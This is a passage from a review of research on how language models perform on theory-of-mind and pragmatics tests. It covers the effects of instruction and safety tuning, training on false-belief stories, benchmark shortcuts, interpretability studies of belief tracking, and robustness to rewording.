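- On Sally-Anne stories about one character's belief, three of the four base models beat the children, as did most of the tuned ones. On stories about what one character thinks another believes, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stayed above the children, and even they fell well below them on the most heavily rewritten version.
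- On the strange stories, the base models did worse than the children on most items, while several large tuned models matched or beat the children throughout.
- On the longer chains, every base model did worse than the children, and so did almost every tuned model except GPT-4.

The children scored low for their age, probably because they had to read from a screen, type their answers and explain them. They averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the easier Sally-Anne stories, so a model could beat them on those stories without a high score. The newer models that de Haan and colleagues tested got nearly everything right on the same two tests.

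Van Dijk and co-authors explain the advantage of tuned models by comparing tuning with growing up. People reward children for communicating cooperatively, which means taking into account what the listener knows and wants. Instruction tuning rewards models for helpful answers, and this may similarly make them better at taking another person's perspective into account. The researchers also cite evidence that models learn most of their abilities before tuning, and that tuning teaches them to apply what they know.

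The tuned models also differed from the base models in size, age and developer, so the study can't separate this explanation from simpler ones. Falcon-7B was the only model tested both with and without tuning under the same name, and the tuned version failed every second-order Sally-Anne question. The tuned GPT-3 model also did badly on the Sally-Anne stories, although the original GPT-3 scored higher than the children on the easier ones.

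Differences in the prompts may account for this. The tuned models had to answer open questions, as the children did, while the base models only had to complete a sentence such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". The researchers also gave the base models the correct answer before asking them to explain it, because these models often went off topic. Some of the gap on the other tests may also reflect how well a model keeps to the question.

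### Implied answers to yes-or-no questions

Not all forms of instruction tuning have the same effect. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, compared them on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." The model is right if it gives the exchange a higher probability when followed by "which means no" than when followed by "which means yes". For ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available, the researchers scored the written answer.

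The table gives the accuracy of some of the models, averaged over six wordings of the prompt. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

| Fine-tuning | Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| None | Cohere-52B | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| On conversations | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction for each set of tasks | Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
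| A new instruction for each example | Cohere-command-52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| A new instruction for each example | GPT-3-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| A new instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

BlenderBot, which was trained on conversations, barely beat guessing on this test. It had only 2.7 billion parameters, so its score is weak evidence of what such training would do for a large model. Flan-T5 did little better than the base models. Its developers had written one instruction for each set of tasks, such as a set of translation problems, and reused it for every example in the set. The best models had learned from a much more varied collection, in which each example had its own instruction.

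OpenAI and Cohere did not publish full details of how they trained their models, so something other than fine-tuning could explain part of the difference. The two Cohere models provide the best-controlled comparison, because Cohere made Cohere-command by fine-tuning Cohere-52B. Cohere-command scored less than two percentage points higher than Cohere-52B without examples in the prompt, and ten points higher with five examples.

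The examples mainly showed the models what format to answer in. When Ruis and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, the two tuned models they tested did just as well. Cohere-52B was also given five examples showing the format but still scored ten points lower, so tuning seems to have improved more than the format of the answers.

It is less clear what fine-tuning improved. Some replies mean much the same in almost any conversation, so knowing the convention is enough to understand them. If someone asks whether you know all these people and you say "Some", you mean no. Other replies depend on the situation. If someone offers you a nightcap and you say "I've gotta get up early", they have to think about why you would mention the morning. GPT-4's lead over Cohere-command came mostly from the conventional replies, and the two models did about equally well on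 those that depend on the situation.

GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the same level as people, when the five examples included written-out reasoning. It had always got one exchange wrong, in which the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered "You can't rely on it", meaning yes, there is a bus. With reasoning, it got this right with five of the six wordings. The same kind of prompt lowered the score of an older tuned model, GPT-3-davinci-001, from 74.5% to 67.3%. Newer models have since done better than people on harder tests of implied meaning, including Gemini-3.5-Flash on a test of irony from television.

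### Safety tuning

Developers generally don't want a chatbot to claim that it is conscious or has feelings, because some users may believe it. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, asked whether discouraging such claims also makes a model worse at reasoning about people's minds. It plausibly could, because psychologists often treat seeing minds in animals or machines as an extension of theory of mind. The researchers tested three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with and without safety tuning.

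The models first answered a questionnaire with items such as "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Safety tuning lowered the average rating by 2.3 points for chatbots, 2.1 for robots and other devices, 2.3 for natural things such as the ocean, and 1.6 for animals. The drop for humans was only 0.7 points and of borderline significance. Safety tuning also lowered the models' ratings of their own consciousness (by 2.1 points), sentience (1.8) and having a soul (2.4).

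The effect of safety tuning went further than developers presumably intended. The tuned models attributed less of a mind to animals than 500 American adults did on the same questions. They were also much less likely to express belief in God.

Performance on theory-of-mind tests changed much less. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy with safety tuning. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's p-values.

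| Test | What the model does | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | Judges statements about two to six nested mental states | −2.4 | −9 to +4 |
| HiToM | Says where characters think an object is | +4.2 | 0 to +9 |
| SimpleToM | Predicts what a character will do or knows | −0.8 | −5 to +4 |

In one SimpleToM story, a can of soup contains broken glass, and Sarah puts the can in her basket. The model has to predict whether she will pay for it or report the danger. The correct answer is that she will pay, because she can't see the glass.

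None of the three changes was statistically significant, and they weren't all in the same direction. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety tuning suppresses models' tendency to attribute minds to non-human things without disrupting their theory of mind. The results are good evidence against a large loss of ability, but they don't rule out a loss of several points on MoToMQA. The three models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

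This result is consistent with the idea that caution caused GPT-4's failures on the faux pas test, because a model can infer as well as before but commit to its conclusion less often. For example, a model might put the chance that Lisa didn't know about the curtains at 85% (the numbers here are invented). If it gives a definite answer whenever its estimate is at least 70%, it answers "no" and passes. If training raises that threshold to 95%, it answers that the story doesn't make this clear, and it fails. With either threshold, it answers "didn't know" when asked which is more likely, because 85% is more than half.

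Kim and colleagues used three theory-of-mind tests, none of which allows the answer "unclear". Depending on the test, the model has to choose true or false, one of several places, or one of two actions. Such tests would miss a change in the threshold, so the results are compatible with the caution hypothesis but don't support it.

Strachan and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's training against made-up details made its models too cautious on the original faux pas question, whereas the safety tuning in the 2026 study mainly concerns harmful requests. A direct test would give the original and reworded faux pas questions to the same model with and without training against made-up details. If caution explains the low scores on the original question, that training should lower the score on that question and leave the score on the reworded one unchanged.

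### Training on false-belief stories

Researchers can also train a model on the kind of problem that the tests contain. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes *ExploreToM*, a program that generates such problems. The program combines events into stories, such as entering a room, moving an object or secretly watching someone else move it, and searches for combinations that a chosen model gets wrong. It tracks every character's beliefs using rules for how each event changes what they know, so it can also supply the right answers. GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on some sets of these stories.

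They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 of the program's questions and answers and tested it on five other collections.

| Collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| HiToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigTOM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning produced large gains on ToMi and HiToM, whose stories, like the training stories, consist of people entering and leaving rooms and moving things. The gains were small on BigTOM and OpenToM, which have more natural stories, and FANToM's conversations showed no gain. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of gain on FANToM to length, since its conversations can exceed 1,000 tokens and their training examples were no longer than 300. That is plausible, but the conversations also differ from the training stories in style and subject.

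The fine-tuning data had to contain stories in which people's beliefs differ, and the more of these it contained, the better the model did on ToMi. When the program that generated the stories combined events at random, everyone ended up with the same beliefs in at least 78% of them. Ordinary text may also contain too few differences in belief, which would help explain why models don't learn to track them from it.

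### High scores with little reasoning

Even very small models can learn to score well. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on 3,200 questions in the style of HiToM and ExploreToM. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answer, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, each with reasoning, and training makes the attempts that end in the right answer more likely.

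The smallest version has half a billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its score on chains of four beliefs from 24% to 86%, although the model had trained only on shorter chains. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46%. Supervised fine-tuning, which involved no reasoning, brought the small model to 88%.

As the small models' scores improved, their reasoning got shorter. The version with 1.5 billion parameters raised its HiToM score from 41% to 79%, while its responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often just repeated the final answer instead of reasoning. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and conclude that models may be able to solve these tests without simulating anyone's mental states.

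A version with 7 billion parameters kept writing full explanations. GPT-4o-mini's score on chains of four beliefs rose from 31% to 92% when the researchers added these explanations to its prompt, and to 77% when they left out the concluding sentence. The explanations evidently contained something useful, but not necessarily an account of who believed what, because a shortcut that leads to the right answer would also help GPT-4o-mini.

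### Gains that don't transfer

A model that has learned to track beliefs should improve on any test that requires it. To check this, Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HiToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and combinations of them. They kept two tests out of the training, OpenToM and one that used FANToM's conversations but asked for a list, for instance of everyone who knows a certain fact, instead of a choice between two answers.

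The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are the tests that no model had trained on.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM, two options | ExploreToM | FANToM, lists | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (step-by-step prompt) | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 59.2 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 45.8 | 59.9 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 43.2 | 60.0 |
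| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 41.8 | 59.4 |

Every model improved greatly on what it had trained on and hardly at all on anything else. A simple way to read such results is to split the gain in two:

gain on the trained test = gain in general ability + gain specific to that test

Training on FANToM raised the model's score by 64.5 points on FANToM's two-option questions and by 0.7 on OpenToM, but lowered it by 2.1 on the list questions. Because only general ability can raise the score on an unrelated test, these results suggest that almost the whole gain was specific to the two-option questions. The model's 91.5% on those questions therefore gives almost no information about how it would do on another test of beliefs.

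A model can improve without scoring higher on a test it wasn't trained on if something else holds the score down, as length may have done for Sclar and colleagues. That is unlikely for the lists, because the conversations were the same. A correct list requires the model to be right about several people at once, but a model that had become much better at judging each person should also have produced more correct lists.

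The untrained model's 27% is also odd, because guessing between two options would score 50%. If all its errors were choices of the wrong option, it must have been repeating the same mistake, and reversing its choices would have scored 73%. Sarangi and Salam mixed true-belief and factual questions into the training to discourage the model from learning such shortcuts, but they could not rule them out.

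The HiToM scores suggest more clearly that the model learned a trick. Before training, it did worse on long chains of belief than on short ones, as expected, scoring 66%, 48%, 29% and 34% on chains of one to four beliefs. After training on chains of one to three, it scored 73%, 78%, 87% and 94%, doing best on the longest chains, which it hadn't been trained on. Training only on chains of four cut its score on single beliefs from 66% to 35%. A model that worked through the chain would have to get the shorter steps right first.

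### The shortcut in HiToM

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that would produce this pattern. In HiToM, the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when one particular character in the chain left the scene, regardless of what the others saw. This rule can be applied without working out what anyone thinks of anyone else's beliefs, and it gives the right answer to 95% of all HiToM questions and 99% of those about chains of three or four beliefs.

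They looked for similar shortcuts in eight collections of questions. For each collection, they had a language model suggest shortcuts based on some of the questions, then measured how well these worked on others. They also checked whether features such as length gave away the right answer. ToMi, HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM had serious shortcuts. OpenToM, ToMATO and two collections that combine text with video did not. Questions that only require tracking where things are were more vulnerable to shortcuts than questions about intentions.

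Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM raised its score on that collection from 62% to about 95%, but lowered its HiToM score from 44% to about 35%. Sarangi and Salam found a similar drop, whereas Sclar and colleagues found a 29-point gain on HiToM after training on the same kind of stories. None of the three studies explains this conflict. Sclar and colleagues used a different model and far more training data (79,700 questions, against 900 for Sarangi and Salam), which may have made narrow shortcuts less effective.

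Training on OpenToM, a collection without obvious shortcuts, gave better results. Reinforcement learning with reasoning raised the model's OpenToM score from 46% to 89%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. Zhong and colleagues then changed a detail in each story so that the right answer flipped, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". The score fell to 81% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and to 66% for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the first model depended less on familiar wording.

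Some of the improvement also transferred to other tests. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the score on ToMATO's conversations from 67.5% to 70.4% and on ExploreToM from 62% to 71%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8% and barely changed the ExploreToM score. The ToMATO result is more convincing because ExploreToM is one of the collections with shortcuts. But the gain on ToMATO was only 3 points, compared with 43 on OpenToM, so most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to OpenToM.

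### Newer training data and methods

Hou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToM-Synth* that training on tests mostly produces overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. Instead of using tests, they built 27,648 training examples from 6,912 combinations of social factors. Reinforcement learning on these examples improved several models' scores on tests of theory of mind, emotional intelligence and social common sense. The models also got better at mathematics, science and logic, so part of the gain probably came from better general reasoning.

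In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short if-then rule before answering, instead of reasoning freely. The method was meant to help models that can identify what a character believes but can't predict what the character will do. In a story about a barista called Noor, for example, the rule might be that if she thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will make the latte with it. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four collections, the average score was 45.5% without training, 67.0% after reinforcement learning with free reasoning, and 74.2% after reinforcement learning with rules.

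The training and test questions came from the same four collections, two of which, HiToM and ToMi, have serious shortcuts. Oh and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to more natural settings and don't show that the models reliably understand mental states. Training rewarded a right answer and a rule containing the word "if", without checking whether the rule made sense. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell when it was given rules written by the two smallest models, even though writing rules had mostly raised those models' own scores. Rules from the larger models generally raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

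## What models compute when they answer false-belief questions

A model might answer a false-belief question by working out what the character saw and missed, or by following a rule that gives the right answer without any reasoning about beliefs, like the one Zhong and colleagues found in HiToM. If the rule works for every story in the test, both methods will produce the same score.

To tell such models apart, researchers can systematically vary the wording of the stories and test many models, because different rules produce different patterns of errors. They can also change part of a model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes.

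### Sixteen versions of one story

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote twelve story templates, with sixteen versions each, for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* Jones and colleagues later reused them in EPITOME. In one template, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. The versions differ in what Sean sees, the order in which the story mentions the two places, and whether the story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

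A model that always chose the old place after "thinks" and the new place after "goes to get" would score 50% on the 192 passages, but 100% on a test with only false beliefs and only the word "thinks".

GPT-3-davinci-002 got 74.5% of the passages right. Its probabilities clearly depended on whether Sean had seen the move, but also on details that had no bearing on what he knew. It gave the box a higher probability if the story mentioned the box first. The word "thinks" made the old location more likely, and "goes to get" did the same for the new one. Some of its right answers were therefore probably due in part to the wording.

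The 83% score for people includes only participants who passed the attention checks. Without any exclusions, people scored 55.8%, or 73.1% counting only answers that named one of the two places. GPT-3 scored higher than both figures, although Trott and colleagues had set their exclusion rules in advance.

### The same stories on 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

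Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge, meaning that they assigned the old place a reliably lower probability when the character had seen the move, even if the wrong answer was still more probable. The statistical test was strict because it corrected for the number of models, so it may have missed small effects in some of the other 27.

Average accuracy was only 56.4%. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. However, OLMo 2 13B did better than a version more than twice as large. Seven other models, including several with 70 billion parameters or more, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, but none scored above 73.4%.

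Both people and models were more likely to choose the old place when the last sentence used "thinks". Trott and colleagues suggest that "John thinks it's in the box" weakly implies that it isn't, perhaps because a speaker who was sure would have worded it differently. A model could learn this association from text.

The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. By contrast, whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers much more than it affected any of the 41 models' answers. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could explain how people respond to "thinks", but not the full extent to which they take the character's knowledge into account. That conclusion applies to the models they tested. De Haan and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, which got full marks on simple Sally-Anne stories, but the test items were different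 and the models' training went beyond predicting text.

A false-belief score is hard to interpret if every question contains "thinks". True-belief stories with the same wording show how much of the score comes from that word.

### How the pattern develops during training

OLMo 2's developers published copies of the model from different points in its training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these copies to see when the ability to answer false-belief questions appears.

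At the end of the main stage of training on text, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions beat chance on false-belief stories only when the last sentence said "thinks". Without that word, they did worse than chance because they tended to name the object's real location. Late in this stage, the 13-billion version also suddenly got worse at true-belief stories containing "thinks". This pattern looks much like a rule of choosing the object's old location after "thinks". Later fine-tuning clearly improved the 13-billion version's answers to false-belief stories without the word, so the finished model relied on more than this rule.

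Rivière and colleagues also changed the last sentence to ask about Anna, the character who had moved the book. Anna always knows where the book is because she put it there, yet OLMo 2 13B's answers about her depended on whether Sean had seen the move and on whether the sentence said "thinks". GPT-3-davinci-003 made the same mistake on Ullman's question about Mark and the cat. Apparently, a model can detect that someone in a story has a false belief without reliably attributing it to the right character.

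Pythia models scored at chance at every size. They had trained on at most about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, but the smallest OLMo 2 model didn't benefit from the extra text. Larger size and more training text seem to help only in combination. This may be why the 41-model study, which estimated their effects separately, found no effect of the amount of text.

### Swapping one component's output

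Controlled wording can rule out only the shortcuts that researchers have thought of. The second approach looks inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing dozens of attention heads, which are small components that bring information from earlier words to the current one.

Sahin and colleagues used causal mediation to find which attention heads affect a model's answers to false-belief questions. They ran the model on one story and recorded a single head's output just before the answer. They then ran it on a second story, replaced that head's output with the recorded one, and measured how much the answer changed. They repeated this for every head.

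The choice of stories makes the method informative. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue because she falsely believes it is still there. In a second story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches Bob move it to Elm Avenue. She will again look on Elm Avenue, but this time her belief is correct.

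If an attention head carries only the answer, copying its output from the first story into the second would make no difference, because both stories have the same answer. If the head instead carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, copying its output should make the model respond as if she had missed the move in the second story. That would push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer for both stories.

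The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

effect = (logit of Juniper − logit of Elm, after the swap) − (logit of Juniper − logit of Elm, before the swap)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the swap raises Juniper's logit from 8 to 9 and lowers Elm's from 12 to 11. Juniper's logit minus Elm's goes from −4 to −2, so the effect is −2 − (−4) = 2. The model still answers Elm, but the head has moved it towards Juniper.

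In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers, the heads that tracked the mismatch were mainly in layers 29 to 35. A largely different group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. Sahin and colleagues identified this second group with pairs of stories in which the answer changed but the mismatch didn't. When the answer and the mismatch changed together, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98). Gemma-2-27B showed the same order and additive pattern.

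### Photographs and computer code

The researchers then tested whether the mismatch heads deal only with beliefs. They used two other tasks with the same structure:

- Photographs. Someone photographs the food truck either before or after Bob moves it. The question is where the photograph shows the truck.
- Python code. A program either makes a separate copy of a list or gives the same list a second name. It then changes one item in the original. The copy keeps the old item, much as Alice keeps her old belief, while the second name leads to the new item.

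The heads that mattered for beliefs mostly also mattered for code (a correlation of 0.87) and for photographs (0.76), although the code task contains no people or story.

A stronger test is whether a signal from one task works in another. Sahin and colleagues chose 22 mismatch heads using the belief stories. For each task, they calculated the average difference in these heads' activity between outdated and up-to-date cases, then added that difference while the model worked on another task. The table gives each signal's effect on the answer as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal.

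| Task the model was doing | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The signal from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, so the signals overlap but are not identical. Shuffling each signal among the attention heads removed almost all of its effect.

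The two models apparently use a general method to detect that a record is out of date. This differs from the usual account of the human brain, in which an area called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

That method is legitimate, because Alice's belief is an outdated record and any correct solution has to treat it as one. A high score on such stories is evidence that the model can tell an outdated record from a current one and retrieve the right value. But it is weaker evidence that the model can work out what someone wants or intends, which may not involve an outdated record.

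### What remains open

Sahin and colleagues propose that the mismatch signal controls which place the later heads attend to. Before any change, those heads attended more to the old place in false-belief stories and to the current place in true-belief stories. Removing the signal from false-belief stories, or adding it to true-belief stories, reversed which place received more attention.

The final answers changed less than the attention did. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 93% to 64%, while adding a random signal of the same strength lowered it to 86%. Removing the signal from false-belief stories lowered accuracy only from 97% to 94%, about the same as a random change. The removal narrowed the right answer's lead but rarely changed which answer came first, so information must also reach the answer by other routes.

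Each story has only two locations, so a signal that leads the model to choose the old location is hard to distinguish from one that only makes it less likely to choose the new one. Adding a third location, as researchers did in children's false-belief tests, would help tell them apart.

The old place is also always mentioned first, so a supposed mismatch head might just favour the first place in the text. The researchers checked this with code, where they could keep the answer's position fixed. The heads still had an effect, including those chosen using the belief stories. Nobody has made the same check on the stories themselves.

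The belief stories came from three templates, and the researchers did not test nested beliefs or the more varied stories in *ExploreToM*. They leave open whether the models also have components that deal only with beliefs.

### Keeping track of who believes what

A model must do more than detect a mismatch when several people believe different things. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined how Llama-3-70B tracks who believes what. In a story like theirs, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

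The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. It stores the labels of the corresponding character and container alongside each drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the matching drink, then retrieves the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

In one experiment, researchers moved a model's activity from a story whose correct answer was "tea" into a story whose correct answer was "coffee". When the activity came from certain middle layers, the model answered "beer". Tea was the first drink mentioned in its story, and beer was the first mentioned in the coffee story, so the activity must have contained a reference to the first drink rather than the word "tea". Moving activity from later layers did produce "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

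If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, a further lookback adds her actions to what he knows. The researchers stated who could see whom, so the model didn't have to infer it. In tests by Pi and colleagues, GPT-4 failed to infer this when the container was transparent.

Other experiments also suggest a general mechanism. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It found that models with 7 billion parameters store the believed colour and the real colour in the same form, and that separate activity at the question selects which colour to report. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found that a selector trained on one kind of context also worked on others, including beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical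 situations.

A result in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The paper's AI system, which designs and runs its own experiments on language models, found a single attention head in Pythia-1B that was important for questions about other people's beliefs. For example, a text might say that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. Switching off this head cut accuracy on what James believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on where the final really is fell only from 78% to 71%.

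This shows that different heads can handle the belief and the fact. It doesn't show that the head is specific to beliefs, because the reported experiment didn't include a comparison case such as an outdated photograph. The question is also much easier than a false-belief task, because the text states what James believes. Pythia models were at chance on the stories where they had to infer a belief from what the character saw.

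### Beliefs and implied meanings

If a model uses general components for beliefs, it might also use some of them to understand hints and irony. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested this in two ways in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026).

They first compared 48 models' scores on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions with their scores on 16 sets of pragmatic questions, which ask what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The correlation was 0.68, so one score accounted for about 46% of the variation in the other. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than grammar and logical-inference scores did.

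This is a much closer relationship than Gernsbacher and Yergeau found between many of the tests in people, but the comparison is misleading because the models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on both kinds of question. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to adults would probably also show a high correlation between almost any two tests.

In the second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined 20 of the models and identified units (single numbers in a model's internal activity) that responded differently to stories requiring theory of mind and to similar stories that didn't. They then switched off these units, which made up at most 1% of all units. As a control, they switched off the same number of units whose responses differed least between the two kinds of story.

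Switching off the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic questions more than the control did. Scores on the grammar and inference tests didn't reliably fall. This supports the idea that models use some of the same components to answer theory-of-mind and pragmatic questions.

The extra damage was small, though. On the study's statistical scale, accuracy fell by 0.25 on theory-of-mind questions, only 0.06 more than in the control, and by 0.30 on pragmatic questions, only 0.07 more. The control, which switched off seemingly irrelevant units, did about three quarters as much harm.

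Two other findings weaken the case for components devoted to social reasoning. The researchers had predicted that pragmatic scores would fall more than scores on the grammar and inference tests, but the difference wasn't reliable. Switching off the theory-of-mind units also did similar harm to entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are as a text describes changes. Switching off units chosen specifically with stories about communication didn't have the predicted effect either, which the researchers found puzzling.

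Among models like these, those that score high on false-belief tests are more likely to score high on hints or irony. Much of that link may come from general ability and from keeping track of a story, so a false-belief score can't replace a test of hints or irony.

### Smaller models and single-word answers

Researchers need access to a model's weights to change its internal activity, and the developers of the leading models don't release those weights. The studies of internal activity therefore use older models, most of them almost certainly much smaller than the leading ones. The largest is Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues studied lookbacks. The main results of Sahin and colleagues come from a model with 14 billion parameters.

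The experiments also examine the activity that leads directly to a short answer, often a single word. A reasoning model may first write hundreds of words, including a list of what each character saw. Once it has written "Alice did not see the truck move", it can use that sentence in later steps. The model could then detect the mismatch between Alice's belief and the truck's location much earlier than it answers, at a point these experiments don't examine.

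## What the scores are evidence of

When a small change to a story turns a model's right answer into a wrong one, researchers disagree about what this shows. Some conclude from the wrong answer that the model was only matching patterns. Others conclude from the right answer that the model has the ability but doesn't always use it. Others blame the tests, which psychologists wrote for people. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman add that many of these researchers are answering different questions, because they haven't agreed on what it would mean for a model to have theory of mind.

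### A multiplication table that keeps growing

The case that the scores reflect pattern matching rests on Ullman's argument that a few odd failures can outweigh many successes. Hu, Sosa and Ullman extend his multiplication example to models that improve over time. In their version, a program multiplies by looking up products in a table. Whenever it gets one wrong, its developer adds the right answer to the table, so its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply.

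They call this "training away" a test. Ullman was reluctant to supply a systematic set of variations because of this danger. They worry about it most with models that a company can update at any time, so they recommend testing models that don't change, preferably open ones.

This doubt applies to newer reasoning models' good results on Ullman's alterations. De Haan and colleagues changed the stories but kept the alterations, so a model could have learned a list of exceptions for see-through boxes and phone calls. The doubt weakens as the list grows, because a list that works for new characters and objects already does much of what a general method would do.

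A model can also give the right answer about a belief for reasons unrelated to the belief. In one example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because people keep forks there. Kosinski's reversed stories, which swap popcorn and chocolate, guard against this, but many other tests have no such check.

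The main reply to the pattern-matching view is that altered stories are also harder in ways that have little to do with reasoning about minds. Hu, Sosa and Ullman point out that as models improve, researchers need more complicated stories to make them fail. These stories also test whether a model can follow a longer text, keep track of more characters or reason about physical objects, just as psychologists' tests of three-year-olds also measured abilities other than understanding minds.

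Turning an acted scene into text adds another difficulty. A child watching puppets sees everything in the room and decides what matters, whereas a reader assumes the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. Suppose the story about Sam and the transparent bag also says that she can't smell or taste what is inside. Someone watching Sam would learn nothing from this, but a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label.

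One of the stories by Shapira and colleagues has a similar problem. A hard drive contains audio files, but "confusingly" its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The expected answer is that she believes her boss, but the word "confusingly" suggests that someone in the story will be confused. People who know they are taking a test may be better than models at ignoring such hints, though nobody has shown this for these stories.

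An error on an altered story is therefore good evidence of pattern matching only if people get the same story right. They generally did in the story where Mark phoned John about the cat, but they didn't in the one with the glass chest.

### The same unsteadiness on easy questions

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the question is simple and isn't about minds, so wording effects on theory-of-mind tests don't by themselves suggest a weakness specific to reasoning about minds.

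Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 136 easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each task had four close versions, which differed in details such as names, clause order or the look of the picture. Each model answered every version six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or sixteen right answers in a row.

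The five best models got 96–98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single tries right and scored 63.0% on the stricter measure.

A fall of some size is unavoidable. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, its chance of sixteen right answers would be

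0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The best models did much better than this, so they must have repeatedly missed the same questions. For each of the top twelve models, 61–85% of the tasks with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the models gave only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined.

These models can therefore fail one version of an easy task and pass three others that look equally easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of using the detail that had changed. GPT-3-davinci-003 made much the same mistake when it treated Ullman's altered stories as ordinary false-belief tasks.

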